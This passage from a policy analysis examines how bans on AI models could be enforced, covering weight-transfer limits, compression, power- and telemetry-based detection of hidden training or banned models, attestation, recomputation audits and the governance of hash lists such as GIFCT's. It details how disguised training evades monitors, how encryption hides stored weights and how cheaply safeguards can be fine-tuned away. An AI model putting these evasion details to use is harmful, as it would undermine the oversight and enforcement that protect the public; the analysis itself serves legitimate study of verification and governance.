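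The protection weakens as files get smaller, since the same limit would delay a 500-gigabyte model by only 4.6 days. The limit also covers only network traffic, so the company still has to control who can enter the building and handle the disks. Developers regularly move weights between their own data centres, and a mistake in approving one of those transfers could let weights bypass the limit.

If a government banned a closed model, traffic limits could help keep its weights from becoming public while officials arranged to destroy them. These limits don't help with a model like Kimi K3, whose developer published the weights.

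### Sharing a copy that is already out

Once one copy is public, everyone who downloads it can supply others. If one person starts with Kimi K3 and every holder passes on one complete copy at a time at 100 megabits per second, each transfer takes about 35 hours. The number of copies then doubles every 35 hours and exceeds 1,000 after ten doublings, or about two weeks. At 1 gigabit per second, reaching 1,000 copies takes about a day and a half.

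A 4-gigabyte film would reach 1,000 people in under an hour on the slower connection. The larger file therefore gives enforcers some time, but they would have to act quickly. Meta's contractor sent its takedown notice to GitHub 17 days after the LLaMA leak. On the same assumptions, about 3,500 people would have Kimi K3 after 17 days.

The calculation overestimates how fast a model would spread in some ways, because many home connections upload more slowly than they download, some have a monthly data limit, and most people don't want a file they can't run. But it also leaves out hubs such as Hugging Face, which can serve thousands of people at once, so a model that a developer publishes there can spread as fast as people request it.

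### Running a model that fills a server

Running a model is much harder than storing it, because the weights have to be in memory. A disk is too slow to supply them as the model needs them. A typical laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists only one compatible Dell machine, a server built around Nvidia's B300 chips with more than 2 terabytes of fast memory. Such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

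Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all its weights belong to small sub-networks called experts, and each layer that has them uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. The model therefore uses only 104 billion weights per token, which requires little computation for a model of its size. But the experts used change from token to token, so the computer has to keep all 2.8 trillion weights available.

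Memory speed also limits how fast the model can write. A rough ceiling is

tokens per second = memory speed / bytes read per token

At 4 bits each, 104 billion weights take up 52 gigabytes. An ordinary desktop computer reads about 100 gigabytes per second from memory, so it could produce about two tokens per second if the model fit in memory. Reading the weights from a fast solid-state disk at 7 gigabytes per second would take about seven seconds per token. One data-centre chip can read its memory about 80 times as fast as the desktop.

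Most people who want to use K3 therefore pay someone else to run it. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies running models. Most charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. MacCarthy's case for an enforceable ban depends on reaching companies like these.

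Organisations with their own servers don't need a provider. Control over American chips might not stop them either, because Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its own hardware, according to TechNode.

### What shrinking a model costs

Quantization can reduce the memory a model needs, but the model loses more quality as the number of bits falls. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open-weight models, tested this on Kimi K3. According to Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, its "2-bit" version takes up 861 gigabytes and reaches about 90 per cent "top-1 accuracy", apparently a measure of how often its top-ranked next token matches the original's. The "1-bit" version takes up 594 gigabytes and reaches 78.9 per cent. These labels are approximate, since 594 gigabytes works out at 1.7 bits per weight.

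Even the smaller version is too big for nearly every home computer. Unsloth suggests an Nvidia DGX Station, which is a very powerful desktop computer, or a Mac Studio linked to another device with 128 gigabytes of memory. In *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, Atomic Chat offers a version of about 540 gigabytes and warns that even well-equipped machines have at most 512 gigabytes of memory.

Another uploader has cut K3 further, to 330 gigabytes, or less than one bit per weight on average. The table gives the scores the uploader reports in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF*.

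| Test | Full model | 330 GB version |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95% | 95% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 96% | 92.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85% | 79.5% |

Compression raised the share of wrong answers from 4 to 7.5 per cent on AIME and from 15 to 20.5 per cent on MMLU. The uploader has not yet published the method, and these tests are too short to show how well the model would manage a long task, where small losses matter more. If a model must get all 100 steps of a task right, it finishes 37 per cent of tasks when it succeeds at 99 per cent of steps, but only 13 per cent when it succeeds at 98 per cent. A compressed model might therefore answer questions nearly as well as the original but be much worse at carrying out a cyberattack on its own.

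A determined hobbyist can already run somewhat smaller models. Unsloth's *Kimi K2* describes a 1.8-bit version that shrinks that one-trillion-weight model from 1.09 terabytes to 245 gigabytes. This version generates about five tokens per second on a computer with one 24-gigabyte graphics card and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory. That is fast enough for a conversation, but generating a million tokens, which an AI agent might use on a large project, would take more than two days. A provider would charge $15 for the same amount of K3's output.

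Pruning can also greatly shrink a mixture-of-experts model. Judging by the dimensions on its model page, about 97 per cent of Kimi K3's weights belong to the experts, so removing half the experts would nearly halve the file. The loss in performance would depend on which experts were removed. Developers usually train a pruned model further to recover some of the lost performance, which takes skill and computing power that most downloaders don't have.

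### Smaller successors

Releasing a newer, smaller model can reduce the obstacle of file size more than compressing an old one. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, with 744 billion weights, in June 2026. It scored 46.2 on DeepSWE, a test of programming agents, while Kimi K3 scored 67.5. In late August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, which has less than half as many weights as GLM-5.2 and about a ninth as many as K3. It scored 63.4, according to Park's article. Developers reported many of these scores themselves and ran the tests with different software, so a gap of a few points means little, but the 17-point improvement over GLM-5.2 is large.

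At 4 bits, GLM-5.3-Flash takes up about 160 gigabytes and uses 9 gigabytes of weights per token. By the earlier formula, a desktop computer with enough memory could run it at about 11 tokens per second. Someone who could not run Kimi K3 at home in July could run a model with a similar programming score a month later.

File size will continue to hinder people who want the most capable model available. But a law might ban any model with a particular dangerous ability, and the smallest model with that ability will probably keep getting smaller. Uren cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If a dangerous ability appeared first in a closed model, the public might be able to download a very large model with the same ability within a year, and a much smaller one not long afterwards.

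### Does size help enforcers?

Few developers publish models with more than a trillion weights, so a list of the originals would be short. Hosting them is also expensive. Large cloud companies commonly charge 5 to 9 cents for each gigabyte a customer sends out, or $78 to $140 per download of Kimi K3. Some hosts charge much less, but a volunteer would still struggle to replace a hub that offers the file for free. The whole members-only archive described on the Korean PyTorch forum was smaller than one copy of K3.

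The advantage doesn't extend to adapters, which are easy to share once people have the base model.

Large models are also easy to notice in cloud storage, because providers measure each customer's usage for billing. A provider could pick out accounts that hold more than a terabyte and compare their files with a hash list. Size alone would be poor evidence, since film-makers, laboratories and companies with ordinary backups also store that much. If one in 1,000 such accounts held a prohibited model, searching them all would intrude on 999 innocent customers for each offender.

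Encryption removes most of this advantage. If a customer encrypts the files before uploading them, the provider can still see the total amount of data but can't compute hashes or fingerprints of the weights. Backup programs often pack files together first, so the provider may not see the sizes of the individual files either. Only the owner can see an encrypted copy on a disk at home.

The owner still has to decrypt the weights to use them, and needs as much memory as before. Running the largest models requires an owned or rented server, so enforcers may be more likely to notice a model when it is running than when it is stored.

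## Can a banned model be detected while it runs?

Encryption can hide a stored model, but a running model uses electricity, heats the chips and usually sends answers over a network. Workload classification means inferring from such signals what a chip or data centre is doing. In tests, researchers can tell AI work from other computing, and training from inference, with high accuracy. There is much less evidence that anyone could identify a particular model this way. Having data centres prove that they run only approved models looks more promising, but it requires their cooperation.

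An enforcer could try to determine whether a chip is doing AI work, whether it is training a model or running one (inference), and which model it is. Each is harder to determine than the last. Most of the research is on detecting hidden training, because it is meant to verify limits on building new models. Somebody who uses a banned model is doing inference, as every lawful chatbot company does, so the enforcer has to identify the specific model.

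### What an observer can measure

| Signal | How somebody measures it | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | Software reads the chip's own reports of its power, temperature and memory use | The cloud provider, for a rented machine; otherwise the owner and the chip maker |
| Power at the chip | A probe clamps around the chip's supply cable | The owner, who has to let an inspector in |
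| Power at the building | A meter on the site's electricity supply | The owner, or perhaps the electricity company |
| Network traffic | Equipment on the connection records the size and timing of messages | The data centre or a network company |
| Radio emissions | An antenna picks up signals leaking from the chip | Nobody, though this may be illegal spying |

Chip counters are the cheapest option because the sensors are already in the chip. A cloud provider can trust them when checking a customer, because the customer doesn't control the underlying machine. They are much weaker evidence against the machine's owner, because the owner's software handles the readings. An inspector's own probe or meter avoids that problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

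### Is the chip doing AI work, and is it training?

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing to one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings a second. These covered 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. They then trained a program to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data.

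Training is recognisable because the chip's power draw dips briefly at every step. In each step, the model processes some examples, the software works out how to correct each weight, and then it updates the weights. The update depends mainly on memory speed, so the chip draws less power during it. Inference involves only the first of these three parts.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine chip counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other jobs such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their program told training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It also worked on undisguised jobs when they tested it on a type of chip left out of its training data.

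The program wrongly classed about 3.1 per cent of other work as training. If a cloud provider judged every half-minute separately, a chip that never trained anything would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The provider could reduce that number by waiting for several alarms in a row or setting a stricter threshold, but it might then miss short training runs.

An inspector who can measure only a building's electricity use may still be able to detect a large training run inside it. In such a run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false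 alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

Those results come from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and they built the model of inference themselves. They also warn that the program detects a rhythm rather than training, and some lawful inference, such as a group of servers that only process incoming prompts, may have a similar rhythm.

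All three teams also tested training that an operator was trying to hide.

| Study | Signal | Undisguised work | Hidden training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected in the hardest tests |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power at the chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected in three tests; 48–88% in the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power at the building | At least 96% of runs detected | As few as 27% of five-minute periods detected, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

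Hiding a training run slows it down, which would matter to a company racing to build a frontier model. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, hiding slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Based on a small language model that Kimpson and colleagues trained, the best-hidden runs in the simulated data centre would have needed about 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

These methods could help enforce the pause on large training runs in Sanders and Casar's bill. They would do less against people who alter a model that is already public. Fine-tuning away a large model's safeguards can take as few as 3 × 10^16 operations. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, an A100, an older Nvidia chip, could do that in about a minute and a half. Nobody is likely to notice such a short job from a building's total power use.

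### Which model is it?

Models of different designs produce different patterns in a chip's power use and temperature. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, recorded the power and temperature that an Nvidia A40 reported while it ran various models. They made 100 two-minute recordings of each model, with about seven readings a second. Their program identified a model's family with 95 per cent accuracy for eight language models and 91.25 per cent for eight vision models. It still worked out details of a model's design, such as the number of layers, with over 89 per cent accuracy when other programs were running on the same chip.

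Other signals carry similar information. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered the designs of neural networks from radio emissions picked up several metres from the chip. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports an accuracy of up to 97.6 per cent. sept-usc's *Wave* is research software that uses more detailed chip counters. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it told families of inference work apart with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but the measurements made each job take 13 to 54 times as long. Because of this slowdown, a data centre could use it only for occasional spot checks.

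Encrypted network traffic also differs between models. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) compares ten language models answering the same prompt. They differed in how often packets arrived, how long the answers took and how the text was spread over time. Some of that timing comes from the provider's hardware and software, so the same model could look different on another company's servers. If someone uses the model directly on the machine that runs it, there may be no outside traffic to measure.

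These experiments are far from showing that the method could reliably identify a prohibited model in real use. Chaudhuri and colleagues' program chose among a few known models, the largest language model had about 3 billion weights, and the team let the chip cool between recordings. A real data centre might run any of thousands of models, several at a time.

A more basic problem is that these methods reveal a model's design, which a fine-tuned model normally shares with its base. A lawful image generator and a copy tuned to produce abuse images do almost the same calculations with slightly different numbers. Weight fingerprints can sometimes tell such models apart, but only if the checker can read the weights. These methods would be more useful against a banned base model with an unusual design, such as one with 896 experts in a layer. A match could give officials a reason to inspect the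 machine, but it would be weak evidence in court.

### Can an inspector record what approved work looks like?

An inspector could record the approved models and investigate anything else, instead of learning to recognise every banned model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector confirms that the chips are running a particular approved model and records their power draw as a baseline. After that, the inspector needs only the power readings and checks that they stay close to the baseline.

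Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this method on 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from one H200 GPU. The approved activity was answering prompts with a small language model or sitting idle, and Kimpson trained the detection program only on recordings of that activity. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. When run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved activity.

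An alarm meant only that the work was undeclared. The program reacted as strongly to ordinary non-AI computing as to training, so somebody would have to investigate each alarm. The scores for approved and other work also overlapped slightly. On a scale where higher scores mean less familiar work, approved work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and everything else between 0.66 and 0.71.

The baseline has to cover everything the owner is allowed to do. When Kimpson left out the stage in which a model reads its prompt, the program flagged all of that work as suspicious. In one test, Kimpson trained the program without recordings of the idle chip but used some to set the alarm threshold. The threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. When baselines came from a few minutes of a single day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the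 same kind of work on other days. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with work that it should flag.

Kimpson did not test swapping an approved model for a banned one. The program would probably detect a much larger or smaller model, since it could tell reading a prompt from writing an answer, but it might miss a fine-tuned copy of the approved model. The experiment also used only one model, with 168 million weights, whereas a commercial provider may serve hundreds of models, and each would need its own recordings.

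Total electricity use is even less informative. The power that a machine draws is roughly

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation takes, and P₀ is the power for everything else, such as cooling. A meter shows only P. The energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage and on the numbers it is multiplying, so many different workloads fit the same reading.

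Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how far these quantities vary on A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure exceeds 100 per cent because it is a share of capacity for the declared type of arithmetic, and the chip can do some other types faster. With the strictest additional checks, which include re-running the declared work, the amount of hidden work that could go undetected fell to 5.9 per cent.

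That would limit training tightly but inference only loosely. On 1,000 A100s, 5.9 per cent of the rated capacity is about 1.8 × 10^16 operations a second. A training run of 10^25 operations would take 17 years at that rate. Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, or two for each of the 104 billion weights it uses, so the same hidden capacity could produce almost 90,000 tokens a second. Memory speed would cut that figure considerably, but a small group planning an attack could manage with a few hundred tokens a second.

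### How could a data centre prove which model it runs?

A cooperative data centre can offer much better evidence than its power use. Hardware attestation, for example, uses a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip loads the software and weights into a secure enclave, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It computes a hash of what it loaded and signs the hash with the key. A regulator can check the signature and compare the hash with a list of approved models without seeing the weights.

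Cryptographic hashes work much better for checking a running model against an approved list than for finding banned files, because an altered copy of a banned model won't match any approved hash. However, lawful models that nobody has registered would also fail the check, and companies fine-tune new models all the time. A regulator might instead let the enclave compare the weights with fingerprints of banned models and report only whether there is a match. Companies could then run unregistered models, but the check would miss distilled and independently retrained versions of a banned model.

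The enclave could test those versions for dangerous abilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that would prove which model was tested while hiding the weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. It notes that researchers have built a prototype with existing secure enclaves.

Nvidia already sells chips with secure enclaves, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand tampering by a well-resourced government. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists tamper resistance as an open problem, along with the risk of leaking trade secrets. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested an older method that needs less from the chip while it is working. It would save occasional snapshots of the weights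 in the chip's memory so that an inspector could check them later.

A verifier can also recompute a sample of the answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers. If the company records the seed for those numbers, a verifier with the same weights and prompt can repeat the process and should get nearly the same text. The match is not always exact, because computers round numbers in slightly different ways. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which one Qwen model gave 80 different outputs to the same input in 1,000 attempts, even with the random choice switched off. The verifier therefore has to allow for small numerical differences.

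With this kind of check, *DiFR* reports almost perfect detection of models quantized to four bits, using only 300 tokens of output. If recomputing can expose such a small change, it should easily expose a completely different model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an audit for such substitutions and tests it by replacing a Llama model with 70 billion weights with one that has 8 billion.

The verifier only needs to repeat a random sample of the company's recorded answers. If 1 per cent of the recorded answers come from the wrong model, a sample of 300 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these, assuming that each check is reliable. The company has to commit to its records before it learns which answers the verifier will choose.

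The verifier needs the weights to recompute answers, so the recomputation has to happen somewhere trusted. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate verification server. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that recomputes answers inside a secure enclave, so a customer can check a company's secret model. Mathematical proofs that a given model produced an answer would remove the need for trust, but *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the computing they require at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of the original answer. If prices rose in proportion, a million tokens of Kimi K3's output would cost $15,000 to $150,000 instead of $15.

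Attestation and recomputing can both show that a company's declared answers came from an approved model, but not that its chips did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep a register of all their chips' work, so that inspectors can check whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a violation. The register would have to be very accurate to reveal undeclared inference, as the figures for Kimi K3 show. An inspector would probably want to verify the declared work by recomputing answers and look for undeclared work by comparing power use with a baseline.

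### Which computers would this cover?

These methods suit large data centres that officials know about. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of chips produced in 2023, according to a figure that O'Gara and colleagues cite, so a government could plausibly keep track of them. The scheme would cover foreign data centres only if their governments agreed. Scher and Thiergart call monitoring inference difficult because it requires officials to know about every running copy of a model.

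Cloud providers could check many of the customers who rent machines. Rahman and Tajdari cite a proposal for providers to keep records, verify what customers do and sometimes enforce the rules. A provider knows who pays for each server, and few customers need one with enough memory for a model the size of Kimi K3. It could ask those few to identify themselves, declare which model they are running and prove it by attestation. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Identity checks would help investigators find whom to question after an alarm, but wouldn't show which model a customer was using.

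Home computers fall outside nearly all of these proposals. Scher and Thiergart would exclude them deliberately, to spare people who are unlikely to be training a dangerous model. This suits a limit on training but leaves a large gap in a ban on use. A desktop computer with enough memory can run a compressed copy of GLM-5.3-Flash, and most abuse-image generators are small enough for an ordinary gaming computer. Rahman and Tajdari's program also works on gaming chips, but a government would have to put monitoring software on everyone's computer to catch people running banned models at home.

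Limiting the connections between chips would not stop a banned model from running either. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing data centres into groups of, say, 128 chips with slow links to the outside, which would prevent large training runs but still allow chatbots to work. A group of 128 H200s has about 18 terabytes of memory, enough for several copies of Kimi K3, and answering questions in text needs only a slow connection.

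### Is this less intrusive than reading files?

Chip counters and power meters are less intrusive than file scanners because they don't read anyone's documents. Rahman and Tajdari stress that their nine counters contain no weights, training data or user text. A meter that takes two readings a second for an entire building reveals very little about any one customer. A program that scans stored files has to open every file it checks, and most of them have nothing to do with AI.

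More detailed measurements can reveal a lot, however. The traffic patterns that distinguish models also vary with the type of prompt, so a network company looking for a banned model could learn whether somebody was asking about mathematics. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) shows that radio emissions from a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, can expose the prompts and answers of a model with 1 billion weights. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from which experts a mixture-of-experts model selected. Regulators could reduce the risk by limiting how often a meter takes readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's program worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings.

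Monitoring continues for as long as the machine is on, whereas a host can check an uploaded file once. Among the cooperative methods, attestation only has to reveal a hash. Recomputing answers is much more intrusive, because the verifier's system has to process customers' prompts, which may contain medical questions or company secrets. Recomputing them inside a secure enclave would keep human inspectors from seeing those prompts, if the enclave is as secure as its maker claims.

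## Who would control the list of banned models?

Model hubs, cloud providers and data-centre inspectors could check models against one official list. Whoever kept that list would largely decide which models people could download or run. Charities and companies already keep lists of illegal or unwanted pictures and videos, and disputes over those lists show what could go wrong with a list of banned models.

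### Why a secret list gives its keeper power

Nobody can work backwards from a cryptographic hash to the file, so a company that receives a list of a million hashes can't tell whether one of them stands for an abuse photograph or a cartoon of a president. Its software would block both. The person who uploaded the cartoon could not look it up on the list, and might never learn that the list existed.

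The keepers of abuse-image hash lists have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing the images so that the public could check the entries would be a crime, and publishing the hashes would show offenders which of their files investigators already know about.

In December 2008 the IWF made a mistake on another list it keeps, of web addresses for internet providers to block. It added Wikipedia's article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, because the cover showed a naked girl. Some customers saw only an ordinary error message, and a side effect of the block stopped many people in Britain from editing Wikipedia. Wikipedia's volunteers quickly worked out what was happening, but the owner of an obscure website might not have. The IWF withdrew the entry after four days, noting that the picture had been widely available for decades.

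### How keepers run existing lists

The table compares four existing lists with one that British ministers now have the power to create. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is an organisation of technology companies. StopNCII is a British service for adults who fear that someone will share their intimate pictures.

| List | Who adds entries | Does a person check the file first? | Who defines the category? |
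|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Its analysts | Yes, at least three times | Legislators |
| IWF | Its assessors | Yes, and a second team checks the grading | Legislators |
| StopNCII | The person in the picture | No | StopNCII, though each platform applies its own rules |
| GIFCT | Member companies and GIFCT | Depends on who adds it | GIFCT and its members |
| UK intimate image register | A registrar | Ministers have yet to decide | Legislators |

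American law lets NCMEC give hashes to companies but doesn't require the companies to use them. The IWF has no statute of its own and relies on a legal defence for people who copy abuse images to prevent or investigate crime. Neither charity can make a new kind of picture illegal by adding it to a list.

Both have also let outsiders examine their work. NCMEC hired the company Concentrix to audit its list, and the auditors confirmed that 99.99 per cent of the files they reviewed met the federal definition of child pornography. If that rate held for all 12.1 million hashes, about 1,200 would be wrong. Ken Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, reviewed the IWF's work and concluded in 2014 that it was consistent with human rights law. He recommended that a retired judge hear appeals and that the IWF confine itself to child sexual abuse.

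The IWF discloses that the Home Office has funded the taskforce that assesses its images, so the IWF is not wholly separate from the state. This matters little while the category of banned images is narrow and trained people can agree on what a picture shows.

### Lists of intimate images

A victim using StopNCII selects a picture on her own phone or computer, which computes a hash and sends only that to StopNCII. Participating companies look for matches and decide whether each matching picture breaks their rules. Sending only the hash spares victims from showing the picture to another stranger, but it also means StopNCII can't check what the picture shows. Somebody could submit the hash of a news photograph, and only a careful moderator at each company would prevent its removal.

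A similar service could work for models trained to depict one person. The victim could submit the file's hash, and a hub could run the model to check the complaint. For general-purpose models, a nomination should only start an investigation, because anybody could nominate a rival's product for the list.

Schedule 14 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 would give such a list legal force. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the Home Office said a register might help because possessing an intimate picture of an adult is generally legal, so internet providers feel unable to judge whether someone shared it illegally. Ministers must first designate a trusted flagger, an organisation that verifies complaints and passes them to companies. They intend to choose the Revenge Porn Helpline, which runs StopNCII. They plan to study how a full register would work before deciding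 whether to create one.

Since 29 June 2026, ministers have had the power to require companies to remove or block listed pictures, to charge them fees to pay for the register, and to set fines of up to £3 million. These powers could cover foreign services with many British users. The registrar could be an outside body, an appointed individual or the Secretary of State.

If ministers introduce fines, they must let companies appeal against them, but they can choose whether to allow appeals against the registrar's decisions. A website could therefore have a right to challenge its fine while the person whose picture it removed had no right to challenge the listing. Legislators who copy this scheme for AI models should guarantee a right to challenge listings, and should not let a minister maintain the list.

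### How GIFCT's list grew

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube started a hash list in 2016 and brought it into GIFCT, which they founded the next year. The companies disagreed about what counted as terrorism, so they settled on accepting only material linked to organisations on a United Nations sanctions list (GIFCT, 2021). Nearly all the hashes therefore concerned al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and similar groups.

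On 15 March 2019 a far-right gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live. He did not belong to any group on the UN list. GIFCT created a separate label for the footage, and later that year it also made recordings by other attackers eligible.

The attackers' written manifestos were still ineligible. Culliford (2021) reported in July that GIFCT would add them, along with other publications and web links flagged by Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative. It would also draw on lists from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, to cover groups such as the Proud Boys and the Three Percenters. Under the rules that GIFCT (2022) published, a hash qualified if it was linked to the UN list or to an attack for which GIFCT had activated its emergency procedure, or if it matched categories based on behaviour.

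Most hashes on the list now have a behavioural label. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the list held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, representing 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. About 92 per cent of the hashes had a behavioural label, and the table shows how those labels divided.

| Behavioural label | Share |
|---|---|
| Glorifying terrorist acts | 75.6% |
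| Graphic violence | 16.0% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 6.3% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 2.1% |

Because these shares are calculated from hashes, they can exaggerate the importance of one much-copied video. Material from a single killing in Udaipur, India, accounts for almost 120,000 hashes, or 5 per cent of the list. But glorification is also the broadest label and probably the one that depends most on context, since a supporter and a journalist might post the same clip for opposite reasons. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes* cites this dependence on context as one reason terrorist material is harder to classify than child abuse images.

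The emergency procedure may also be expanding. From 2019 to 2025, GIFCT let members share hashes of attackers' footage after 13 attacks. Headlines on GIFCT's *News & Updates* page show five more activations between 18 September and 21 October 2026. There may have been more attacks, or GIFCT may have become more willing to act. In September 2026, GIFCT staff also published an article on how to define "nihilistic violent extremism", a term for violence with little or no political aim.

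### The charge of scope creep

Scope creep means using a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Emma Llansó, then at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, raised this concern in *Wired* soon after the Christchurch attack. Llansó pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew what was on the list, that there was no independent audit or appeal, and that users never learned whether the list had contributed to a removal.

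The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels" in a 2020 essay. Cooperation that began with child abuse images had spread to terrorism and then to foreign influence campaigns, where companies agreed much less about what to remove. Douek accepted that small platforms need help from larger ones, but she objected that a few large companies could set rules for much of the internet, with nobody clearly responsible for mistakes.

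GIFCT's best reply is that the narrow list was also unfair. GNET (2021), the research network that GIFCT funds, argued that even an unbiased UN list could bias GIFCT's list, because the UN lists only groups that have provoked international sanctions. Far-right attackers who act alone rarely provoke them. GIFCT describes its expansions as partly a way to address this bias towards Islamist extremism. Critics could therefore fault GIFCT for ignoring white supremacists if it kept to the UN list, and for scope creep if it went beyond it. There was a reasonable case for each expansion, but no legislature voted on any of them.

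GIFCT also stresses that a match doesn't remove anything automatically, since each company applies its own rules. That protects users of companies with plenty of moderators. But the Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarises a discussion in which participants noted that small platforms have less capacity to review what others send them. By the end of 2025, members had given feedback on only about 2 per cent of GIFCT's hashes. Most of that feedback agreed with the entries, but it doesn't give a reliable error rate because members may not have chosen the hashes at random.

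Some of GIFCT's reforms directly answer its critics. It commissioned the *Human Rights Assessment* (2021) from BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, and adopted a human rights policy the next year. GIFCT (2022) reported that its own staff had also taken over management of the list from the member companies. START, an American centre for terrorism research, then helped GIFCT review the list's transparency and accuracy (*Hash-Sharing Database Review*). For 2026, the members elected Discord and Twitch to a board that the founders had dominated. In its *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (2026), GIFCT promised to keep checking how its tools affect people's rights and to review its progress since 2021.

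Because of these reforms, outsiders can learn much more about how GIFCT works, but the public still can't inspect the entries. Governments have also had a large advisory role. The advisory committee listed on GIFCT's website has members from six governments, the European Union and the UN, but only three from civil society. GIFCT announced a new advisory council in November 2026.

The Global Network Initiative, whose members include companies and human rights groups, warns that governments could use such lists for censorship. It also reports one participant's view that refusing to use them would probably do more harm to human rights, particularly children's, than using them. That view is persuasive for abuse images, which are easy to define, but less so for extremism, whose definition can be stretched. The case for a list of dangerous AI models would depend on how precisely legislators defined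 the danger.

### Why a list of models is harder to supervise

An IWF assessor can check a colleague's decision by looking at the picture. A decision to list a model for a dangerous ability would depend on specialist tests, and officials would keep some of these secret because the questions could help someone build a weapon. Specialists with both sets of weights can check whether one model was derived from another, but they may still disagree, as they did over Huawei's Pangu model.

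A mistake would also affect more files. If NCMEC lists a harmless photograph, companies remove copies of that photograph. If officials wrongly listed a popular base model under a law that also covered models derived from it, hubs might have to remove thousands of models made by other people too.

GIFCT's members included five AI services by the end of 2025, and Anthropic joined that year. If a similar group kept the list of banned models, companies that sell closed models could vote on whether the public may use free alternatives. They might vote in good faith, and Anthropic has said it doesn't want a ban on open-weight models, but each listing could still bring them customers. Nvidia, which bought Hugging Face, has the opposite interest.

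Governments would be tempted to list models for political reasons. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, in 2023 Hugging Face took down several models that could make the Chinese president appear to sing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, then the US president. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models said that making it for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software behind it, and that Hugging Face's rules forbade impersonation without consent. Both reasons seem to apply equally to the Biden models.

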